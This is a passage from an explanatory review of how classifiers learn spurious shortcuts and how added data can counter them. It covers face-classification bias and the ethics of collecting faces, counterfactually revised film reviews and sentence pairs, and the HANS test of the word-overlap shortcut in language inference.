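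Research on public data gives some reason to doubt that balanced training data alone is enough. *FairFace* is a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), a network trained on it reached 94.4% average accuracy on outside photographs. But when Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues trained a standard network on FairFace and tested it on a replica of the parliament portraits, its error rates were again highest for darker-skinned women (*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, 2020).

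There is a similar result in face recognition, a different task that involves deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) trained a network from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of images of each. The network was still less accurate for women. It tended to score two photographs of the same woman as less alike than two of the same man, and photographs of different women as more alike than those of different men.

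### Too few examples, or a shortcut from hair to gender?

The training data could have caused the original errors in two ways. It may have held too few darker-skinned women for the classifier to learn their faces well, in which case the remedy is more photographs of darker-skinned women of every appearance. Or the classifier may have learned a spurious correlation, such as "short hair means man", which fails more often for darker-skinned women because more of them wear their hair short. Correcting that would take photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone.

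In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause of unequal accuracy in IBM's updated service, using their own near-copy of the parliament benchmark. The service classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women correctly, close to the follow-up audit's result. The researchers first changed only skin tone, lightening it in portraits of 212 darker-skinned women. Depending on the method, this corrected the labels of only 5 or 9 women. Darkening the skin in portraits of lighter-skinned women caused at most 2 new errors among 296.

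Then they sorted the women by hair length:

| Accuracy of IBM's service | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

The results support both explanations. Accuracy was lower for short-haired women than for long-haired women at each skin tone, as expected if the classifier used hair length as a shortcut. But accuracy was also lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women with hair of the same length, which the shortcut alone doesn't explain. Short hair was more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than the lighter-skinned women (46%). If both groups had the lighter-skinned women's mix of hair lengths, accuracy for darker-skinned women would rise by about 0.26 × 17 ≈ 4 points, out of a gap of 16.

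Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that hair did not drive the accuracy gap, because the gap persisted in classifiers that saw only the face, with the hair cropped out. In one of these, accuracy was about 80% for darker-skinned women and above 95% for everyone else. But the researchers had trained these classifiers themselves, so the result shows that a gap can arise without hair. It does not show that IBM's service ignored hair. The researchers also found that a network trained on celebrity photographs treated lip and eye makeup as strong evidence that a face was female, which is another shortcut that cropping the hair does not remove.

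Balakrishnan and colleagues reached a different conclusion by generating faces instead of collecting them. They made grids of artificial faces in which one attribute changed at a time, such as hair length or skin tone, and compared people's judgements of each face with the predictions of two classifiers. The classifiers' errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but they did not show the skin-colour bias that appeared in the ordinary portraits. Balakrishnan and colleagues ask whether engineers who read the original audit should conclude that adding photographs of darker-skinned women is the best strategy.

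The generator in their method had learned mostly from lighter-skinned faces, so it may draw darker-skinned ones less faithfully. Hair length is also hard to label consistently. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe almost no lighter-skinned women in the parliament portraits as short-haired, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues put the figure at 46%.

Skin colour by itself therefore seems to matter little, but a shortage of examples could still explain the errors. Recolouring a portrait does not change the shape of the face, the hairstyle or the makeup, and a classifier trained on few photographs of Black women may handle those features poorly. Buolamwini and Gebru had already raised the possibility that darker skin goes along with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

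The companies' improvement does not show whether the errors came from having too few photographs of darker-skinned women or from a learned link between short hair and men. New photographs of darker-skinned women would add to a scarce group, but if most of those women had short hair, the photographs would also weaken the link. Separating the two explanations would require adding photographs of short-haired lighter-skinned women to one copy of the training set and long-haired darker-skinned women to another, then comparing how much each addition reduced the errors.

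### Who supplies the missing faces

In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* published accounts from workers for Randstad, a staffing firm, who had collected face scans for Google, offering people $5 gift cards in return. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) summarises the allegations. Workers said supervisors had told them to seek out people with darker skin, including homeless people, because, according to one former contractor, "they're the least likely to say anything to the media". They also described presenting the scan as a "selfie game" and pressing people to sign consent forms without reading them.

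The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4's facial recognition* (2019) reports that Google said the scans were for the face-unlock feature of its Pixel 4 phone, and that it suspended the programme after the city of Atlanta complained. In an email quoted in The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People*, Google executives said they wanted the feature to work "across different skin tones and face shapes". One unnamed source said that no Google manager was present when Randstad gave the order to focus on Black homeless people in Atlanta. It remains disputed who gave which orders, because the accounts come from contractors who mostly did not give their names.

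The aim in this case was to collect more darker-skinned faces, as the Gender Shades audit had encouraged. That aim does not specify how to treat the people photographed, and the long search needed to find members of a rare group gives collectors a reason to cut corners. IBM avoided the search by building its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs that users had uploaded under Creative Commons licences. Those licences permit reuse, but people uploading holiday photographs could not have foreseen, let alone agreed to, their use in face analysis.

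Critics also object to what the photographs are used for. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found that at least 117 million Americans are in police face-recognition networks, and that African Americans are more likely than others to be stopped by police and searched for in those networks. People who provide photographs to make such systems more accurate may be helping to build a tool that police use against their own group more than against others.

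Defenders of collecting these photographs reply that inaccurate systems also harm darker-skinned people. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* describes the case of Robert Williams, who was arrested in front of his family after a face-recognition system misidentified him. Google similarly argued that a phone lock that works badly on darker skin protects its owner less well.

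This reply is strong when the new photographs are used to train the system that makes the errors, but weaker when companies use it to defend collection in general. Improving gender classification does not by itself improve face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, and many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces when matching one photograph to another.

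A company can also withdraw a classifier instead of collecting new photographs to repair it. IBM stopped selling face recognition and analysis software in 2020, and Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification. This works better for gender classification, which few people would miss, than for medicine, where going without the tool can harm patients with darker skin.

### Consent and payment: Sony AI's FHIBE

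In November 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which holds over 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, participants received detailed information about the project and its potential risks before they agreed to take part. Sony AI paid them, and they reported many of their own characteristics, so nobody had to guess their gender from photographs as the Gender Shades annotators did.

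Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) describes FHIBE as a dataset for evaluating fairness and robustness across differences in people, cameras, lighting and distance. FHIBE is therefore a successor to the parliament portraits rather than to IBM's half a million training images. It has about eight times as many images as the portraits but only about one and a half times as many people.

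The project took three years. The researchers describe it as challenging and expensive, according to a Nature Asia summary that gives no cost. IBM's training set was roughly 50 times as large, so retraining a classifier on faces gathered this way would cost a company much more, unless a small number of well-chosen faces turned out to be enough.

Using people's photographs without their consent has become harder, even for testing. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the parliament portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. It instead offers the products' original outputs, which are enough to recheck the 2017 error rates but not to test a new classifier.

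## Film reviews and sentence pairs: paying people to rewrite examples

New photographs of faces differ from the old ones in many ways, which makes it hard to tell why a classifier improved. Counterfactual revision avoids this problem because a person changes only the part of a text that determines its label. It also doesn't require a list of suspected shortcuts beforehand, which Jigsaw's researchers needed for toxic comments.

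Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tested the idea on two tasks in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to revise examples, then compared classifiers trained with and without the revisions.

### Instructions, checks and costs

In the first task, a classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative. Workers had to rewrite a review to fit the opposite label while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put quotation marks around words of praise to make them sarcastic.

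The team excluded the longest fifth of the source reviews, sampled about 2,500 of the rest, and gave each one to two workers. The two workers usually edited different words. Their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by only 16.2% for the longest reviews. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, then kept one randomly chosen revision for each of 2,440 reviews.

The second task is natural language inference, in which a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors". A worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which the premise contradicts.

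The original pairs came from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 pairs that crowd workers had written. For each pair, workers revised the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, then did the same with the premise, which gave four revisions. Three other workers checked each revision, and the researchers settled any disagreements and discarded about 9% of the data.

Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, for a total of $10,778.14 across the study. The dataset has 2,440 revised reviews and 9,064 revised sentence pairs, according to *PairCFR* (2024), a later method that trains on it, so each usable revision cost about $0.94.

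### Film reviews: the shortcut disappears, on some tests

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers, including a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and BERT, which was already trained on a large body of general text. When trained on original reviews, the recurrent network correctly classified 79.3% of original reviews it hadn't seen but only 55.7% of revised ones, compared with 50% for guessing. When trained on both kinds, it correctly classified 81.7% of original reviews (81.5% in the paper's detailed results) and 92.0% of revised ones.

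| Training reviews | Recurrent network: original | Recurrent network: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,414 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,707 original and 1,707 revised | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

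Simple word-counting classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. When a worker turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, the word "horror" stays in place. It then appears once with each label, so it predicts neither label within the pair.

A classifier trained only on revised reviews learns the shortcut in reverse. Horror films got more than their share of negative reviews, so their revisions are mostly positive. The recurrent network trained that way scored 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on original ones.

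This reversal also makes the revised test set unusually hard for a classifier trained on original reviews, because the classifier's shortcuts give the wrong answer far more often than they would on ordinary reviews. The 55.7% is therefore good evidence that the network relied on shortcuts, but it isn't an estimate of how often the network would fail in use.

The share of revised reviews in the training data also matters. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,707 revisions to 19,000 original reviews, the recurrent network scored 79.5% on revised reviews, compared with 92.0% when it was trained on far less data. The revisions made up only 8% of the larger set, so "horror" still predicted a negative review.

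### Sentence pairs: what one revised example is worth

For the sentence pairs, Kaushik and colleagues also controlled for training set size. They compared BERT trained on the 1,666 original pairs and their 6,664 revisions, about 8,300 examples in all, with BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on revised pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,666 original | 72.2% | 49.6% |
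| 1,666 original and 6,664 revised | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Both 8,300-example sets add the same number of pairs to the set in the first row. On original test pairs, adding revised pairs raised accuracy by 1.3 points and adding more original pairs raised it by 5.6, so a revised pair helped about a quarter as much as an original one. On revised test pairs, the gains were 17.5 and 5.8 points, so a revised pair helped about three times as much. Even a classifier trained on 500,000 original pairs was less accurate on revised test pairs than one trained on the mixed set, though it was 17 points more accurate on original test pairs.

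The value of a revision therefore depends on the test. Training on revised data gives a classifier an advantage on the revised test set, because the same pool of workers wrote both under the same instructions and the classifier can learn their editing habits as well as the meaning of the sentences. Revised film reviews do have a recognisable style. BERT distinguished them from the originals 77.3% of the time, but for sentence pairs it did little better than always choosing the more common kind.

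Kaushik and colleagues also measured a shortcut more directly by training a recurrent network on the hypotheses alone, which should not be enough to tell whether a premise supports them. With 500,000 original pairs, the network still labeled 69.0% of original pairs correctly, because the SNLI workers had tended to use certain words for certain labels. Accuracy was 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs and 44.0% after training on the mixed set, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. Three of the five versions of each pair share the same hypothesis but have different labels, so the hypothesis alone is a less reliable clue to the label.

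### Tests on text that nobody had revised

A test set from another source favours neither kind of training data. For sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues used Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews, and compared the mixed set with the same number of original film reviews:

| Test set | Recurrent network: original only | Recurrent network: mixed | BERT: original only | BERT: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
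| Amazon | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

These gains are the best evidence for counterfactual revision. Product reviews don't discuss horror films, so a classifier that has learned to use opinions instead of genres should do better on them, and it did.

The result was different for sentence pairs. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) repeated the size-matched comparison with RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, and tested it on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from ten other sources of text. Training on the mixed set gave better results than training on the 1,666 original pairs alone, but no better than training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs.

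A lack of variety may explain this, since a revision repeats most of its original. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, while the mixed set of the same size contained 42,500.

The mixed set also made one shortcut worse. In SNLI, words such as "no" and "never" often mark a contradiction. Huang and colleagues used a test that appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the meaning. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the mixed set than after training on either the ordinary pairs or the 1,666 originals. They suspect that workers often created contradictions by adding a negation, which strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

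### Joshi and He: editing some real features can hide the others

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the mixed results with a simple model. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and several numerical features:

feature = y × μ + random noise

The number μ is the strength of a feature's link with the label. This link holds everywhere for real features, but for the shortcut it holds in the training data and not when the classifier is used. A linear classifier predicts the label y as a weighted sum of the features, and training finds the weights that minimize the average squared error. Training on unrevised data gives weight to the shortcut because nothing in that data distinguishes it from a real feature.

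A perfect revision flips the label and changes every real feature by −2yμ, to the value typical of the opposite label, but leaves the shortcut unchanged. Across the original and its revision, the shortcut's value appears equally often with the labels +1 and −1, so the classifier's weight on it falls to zero.

If the worker changes only some of the real features, the others stay the same when the label reverses, just as the shortcut does. Training therefore gives them zero weight too.

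This small example of the damage has three equally strong real features whose squared strengths add up to 1, a shortcut of strength 1, and noise with variance 1. The last column is the average squared difference from the ideal classifier's output once the shortcut no longer tracks the label.

| Training data | Weight on real feature A | Weight on real features B and C | Weight on shortcut | Error |
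|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.19 | 0.19 each | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Revisions change A, B and C | 0.29 | 0.29 each | 0 | 0 |
| Revisions change only A | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the revisions removed the shortcut but left the classifier worse than it would be with no revisions, because it now depends entirely on A. Joshi and He claim that this happens whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the real signal, measured by squared strength, but solving the model directly from its definitions gives a threshold of 50%. If workers changed both A and B, for instance, the error would be 0.10, which is better than training on originals only. With either threshold, revisions that always change the same thing can do harm.

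Their real-text example is a premise about a lady and her two children eating a pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis creates a contradiction, and so does changing "two children" to "three children". A classifier trained only on revisions of the first kind could learn to compare verbs and ignore numbers.

Joshi and He sorted the SNLI revisions by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type, then tested it on revisions of every type. The model trained on insertions reached 79.3% accuracy on other insertions but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs reached 69.3% on those negation edits. Training on revisions that replaced whole phrases worked better on other types, probably because that category is so broad.

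The revisions strengthened two shortcuts already in SNLI. On the same appended-negation test, accuracy was 57.5% with ordinary pairs and 49.6% with revised data. Classifiers also relied more on word overlap, assuming that sentences sharing most of their words agree.

### How far the criticism reaches

Much of this evidence comes from experiments that replaced ordinary examples with revised ones. Adding revised examples to the existing data helped, as Huang and colleagues found on MNLI. Joshi and He also found that revised data worked better than ordinary data on MNLI when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With larger sets, ordinary data did better.

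In a 2021 study, Kaushik and others added noise to parts of the training text. Noise in the words that workers had edited hurt classifiers more than noise elsewhere, which suggests that the edits pick out real features. Joshi and He accept this but argue that the edits pick out too few of them. In their own experiment, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. The remedy would be to ask workers for more varied edits, so the disagreement is more about how to collect revisions than whether to collect them.

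The difference between the two tasks fits this explanation. A review's sentiment depends mostly on its opinions, so a worker who reverses a long review has to change several of them. Two short sentences can contradict each other through a verb, a number, a place or a negation, so one small edit is enough to change the label.

Stronger pretrained networks also seem to gain less from revised examples. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% after training on Joshi and He's revised data, against 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, but RoBERTa did worse with the revised data, scoring 70.0% against 73.8%. Pretraining on a great deal of text may already provide most of what a network could learn from the revisions.

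### When a revision is worth its price

Comparing equal numbers of revised and new examples is fair only if a revision costs as much as a new example. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) instead compared datasets built on equal budgets, for the task of answering yes/no questions about a passage. Workers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer, and other workers checked the new question by answering it.

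Suppose a new question costs 1 unit, a revision costs r units, and each new question comes with three revisions. A group of four then costs 1 + 3r, and a budget of 1,500 units buys 1,500 / (1 + 3r) groups:

| Price of a revision, relative to a new question | New questions | Revisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revisions bought | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 1.0 | 375 | 1,125 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 536 | 1,607 | 2,143 |
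| 0.33 | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 |

Khashabi and colleagues found that buying revisions gave better classifiers than buying new questions when a revision cost at most 0.6 times as much as a new question. When the prices were equal, the two approaches performed about the same. They put the real prices at $0.20 for a revision and perhaps $0.60 for a new question, a ratio of 0.33. At that ratio, they estimate that revisions improve results by about 10% on questions that experts had edited and by about 5% on questions from another dataset. The second test set has only 260 questions, so a difference of 5 points there is 13 questions.

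The finding therefore depends on the price ratio, and the evidence about that ratio conflicts. The $0.60 is a guess at a typical price. Joshi and He cite a 2020 study by Bowman and others that found revisions and new examples cost about the same. Huang and colleagues also assume equal costs, and conclude that there is no obvious reason to pay for revisions as training data.

The price ratio also changes with the task. Film websites already hold thousands of reviews with star ratings, so an extra ordinary review costs almost nothing, while a revision costs about $0.94. Paying for revisions there makes sense only to remove shortcuts. When real examples are scarce, as with questions in a language with few speakers online, it may be impossible to buy more. Khashabi and colleagues' result at a price ratio of 1 suggests that revising the few available examples would work about as well as finding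 new ones.

### Revisions written by language models

Language models have cut the price of writing a revision. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes a system that generated 10,000 pairs of examples for about $427 in model fees. The researchers kept roughly 4,000, so each kept pair cost about $0.11, roughly a ninth of what Kaushik and colleagues paid. The comparison is loose because the pairs were questions about charts and people didn't check most of them.

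The quality of a revision is harder to judge. If a developer accepts one only because it changed a classifier's answer, the new example may enter the training set with the wrong label. This risk is greatest when the classifier relies on a shortcut, because a language model could change the classifier's answer by editing the words the shortcut depends on. Training on that revision would then reinforce the error it was meant to correct.

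Earlier systems already did about as well as people on average. *DISCO* (2022), which used GPT-3 to revise sentence pairs, reports that 83% of its revisions had the intended label, one point more than revisions by people. In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used a trained classifier to find the words that mattered most, had a language model replace them, and kept the results that the classifier accepted. They tested a large version of RoBERTa on six sets of sentence pairs from outside its training source. It averaged 75.1% when trained without revisions, 78.1% with human ones and 78.3% with machine ones. However, the machine could revise all 20,000 training pairs, while the human revisions covered only 1,666.

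Even poor revisions can be useful for training. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model rewrite sentences from film reviews more freely. They read 50 rewrites from their better-performing version and found that only about half had changed the sentiment. Yet adding 2,203 of these rewrites to 8,173 original sentences raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.4% to 91.9%. Adding 2,203 human revisions instead gave the same accuracy on Amazon reviews, but did better on Twitter posts (80.3% against 78.7%).

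In a larger check, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025, *Truth or Twist?*) asked 90 people to label revisions by five openly available language models. For sentences from film reviews, people agreed that the sentiment had changed in only 42% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and method. The researchers also tested other language models as judges, but even the best differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average, and they concluded that the process still needs human checks.

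More recent work directly compares training on machine and human revisions. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model revises a text and a classifier labels the result. The model tries again with feedback, up to five times, until the label changes. The table shows one version, in which the feedback lists the words that influenced the classifier most. The sentence-pair columns are for revised hypotheses.

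| Revisions added in training | Film reviews: original | Film reviews: revised by people | Sentence pairs: original | Sentence pairs: revised by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 50.1% | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| By people | 92.7% | 91.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| By a language model | 93.1% | 90.1% | 39.4% | 36.0% |

For film reviews, the language model's revisions were as good as the human ones, and generating them took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor. For sentence pairs they were nearly useless, with results close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so the gap between machine and human revisions may be narrower with today's much stronger models.

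Bad revisions can also lower accuracy. *Macro* (2026) compared three sources of machine revisions on two datasets. One source lowered accuracy by 0.8% on one dataset and 2.2% on the other. Only the paper's own method, which trains the language model to prefer better revisions, improved accuracy on both.

Edits meant to keep the label are easier for machines. *UNMASK* uses them to remove a suspected cue without changing the meaning. After a language model had screened the edits, a human reviewer found that the label still held in 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 sentence pairs. Most errors on sentence pairs were slight shifts in meaning, such as an entailment that had become merely possible.

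Checking may therefore cost more than writing. If three people checked each machine revision at the $0.15 that Kaushik and colleagues paid, the checks would cost $0.45, about four times the $0.11 for writing it. The total of $0.56 would still be well below $0.94, but developers would also have to pay for checking revisions they reject.

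## Sentence inference: a few examples that defeat the word-overlap shortcut

The workers who revised film reviews and sentence pairs did not need to know which shortcuts a classifier had learned. A developer who does know the shortcut can use a program to generate counterexamples at almost no cost per example. Researchers have tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

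The shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". Both hypotheses use only words from the premise, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut accepts both.

### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for the shortcut's source in MNLI, whose training set has 392,702 sentence pairs. They found 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so full overlap predicts entailment 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can handle those with a second shortcut about negation. Without them, only 128 contradicting pairs remain, and full overlap predicts entailment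 94% of the time.

To find out whether classifiers had learned the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It covers word overlap and two narrower versions of it:

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
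| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Constituent: accept any complete phrase or clause from the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

Each shortcut has ten sentence templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 different sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in total. HANS counts contradiction and neutral together as "non-entailment", so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

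BERT, trained on MNLI, got 84% right on MNLI's test set. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts work, it got 95% to 99% right. Where the shortcuts fail, it got 16% right for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. It got every pair wrong when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. Online workers got 76% of a sample of HANS right, with nearly the same accuracy on both kinds of pair, and three linguists got 97%.

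HANS probably overstates how much the overlap shortcut hurts accuracy on ordinary text. The review talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) compares HANS with high-overlap pairs from MNLI. On pairs without entailment, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a low score can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

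### Adding examples from the test's own templates

McCoy and colleagues then generated 30,000 new pairs from the same templates, without repeating any HANS pair, and added them to MNLI. This enlarged the training set by about 8%. BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. The MNLI accuracy of two older networks without pretraining fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and from 67.0% to 63.9%.

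A perfect score could mean only that BERT had learned the 30 templates. The researchers therefore retrained it five times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those six. The results for some of the omitted templates show how uneven the transfer was:

| Omitted template | Does the hypothesis follow? | MNLI only | MNLI plus the other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | No | 0% | 100% |
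| "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" / "The lawyer saw the banker" | No | 22% | 98% |
| "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | No | 0% | 0% |
| "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The actor paid the doctor" | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | Yes | 100% | 3% |

In the fourth row, the added examples created a new shortcut. Without that template, the training set still contained many passive premises labelled "non-entailment", so BERT probably learned to predict "non-entailment" for every passive premise. Additions need to include both labels for each construction, or the classifier may make the opposite mistake.

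The benefit partly carried over to a different test set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Where word overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentence pairs but only from 26% to 33% on long ones, possibly because most HANS sentences are short.

### A few hundred swapped sentences

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested how much a far smaller addition would help. They considered two explanations for BERT's failure. Pretraining might not have taught BERT enough grammar, in which case it would need many examples of each construction. Or BERT might already represent the grammar but have had little reason to use it on this task, in which case a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others too.

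Their best method used an MNLI hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as the premise. A program swapped its subject and object to make a new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the pair "neutral". Nobody checked the generated pairs. Some of the sentences were odd, and some of the labels were doubtful. For example, "The buyer met the seller" probably implies "The seller met the buyer", so "neutral" would be the wrong label for that pair.

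| Accuracy of BERT | No additions | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| HANS lexical overlap, shortcut wrong | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| HANS lexical overlap, shortcut right | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| HANS subsequence, shortcut wrong | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| HANS constituent, shortcut wrong | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

The 405 added pairs are about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, and tripling their number added little to the gain. But part of the gain in the second row came from BERT predicting "entailment" less often, as the third row shows. The average of those two rows is a fairer measure, and it rose from 62% to 75%.

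The improvement spread to constructions that were not in the added pairs. With 1,215 swapped sentences, accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on pairs with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on pairs with prepositional phrases, such as "the judge behind the manager". These results support the second explanation. The results for passives fit the first explanation better, because accuracy on pairs like the doctor and the actor rose only from 1% to 13%. Adding passive sentences instead of swapped ones did no better. Adding pairs with shuffled words and random labels produced no significant improvement, so the gains depended on the grammatical information in the new pairs.

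### The counterexamples already in the data

Later pretrained models did better on HANS without any additions. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, investigated why. They trained each model on MNLI alone:

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
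| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues suspected that the models were learning from counterexamples already in MNLI's training data, rather than relying on pretraining to handle cases absent from it. They found 727 non-entailment pairs in which every hypothesis word appeared in the premise, less than 0.2% of the training set. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, evidently by a stricter rule.

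To test the idea, they removed more and more non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the highest overlap, and HANS accuracy fell. Once they had removed about 25,000 pairs, or 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, like the model with no pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning from rare counterexamples, but they still needed some.

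The rare examples also took longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Min and colleagues trained for three passes and reached about 75% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS with 1,215 added examples, whereas Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes and reached 75.8% with none. The two studies differ in other details, but longer training is an obvious alternative to try before adding examples.

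The number of examples needed also depends on how hard the missing pattern is. Tu and colleagues also used a test called PAWS, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. One pair consists of "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. The usual training set for this task has 364,000 pairs but only 247 such counterexamples, and RoBERTa-large scored 39.5% on PAWS.

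They then trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each test. On HANS, every model quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, models struggled to reach 90% even with all the examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complex grammar. A few hundred added examples can therefore be enough when a simple rule separates the labels, but may not be for harder patterns.

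### Getting more from the existing counterexamples

Developers can also change how the classifier learns from the data it has. One method, which papers call a product of experts, first trains a weak model that sees only the shortcut. He's talk gives the rule for combining it with the main classifier during training:

p(label) ∝ p_shortcut(label) × p_main(label)

Suppose the shortcut model gives a high-overlap pair a 90% chance of entailment and 5% for each other label, and the main classifier gives all three labels equal probability. The combined prediction is 90% entailment. If entailment is correct, the loss is −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.1, and the main classifier learns little from the pair. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, nearly 30 times as large. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs where the shortcut fails. After training, the developer discards the shortcut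 model.

Min and colleagues compare their additions with published results for such methods, all using BERT:

| Method | HANS overall | Overlap, shortcut wrong | Subsequence, shortcut wrong | Constituent, shortcut wrong |
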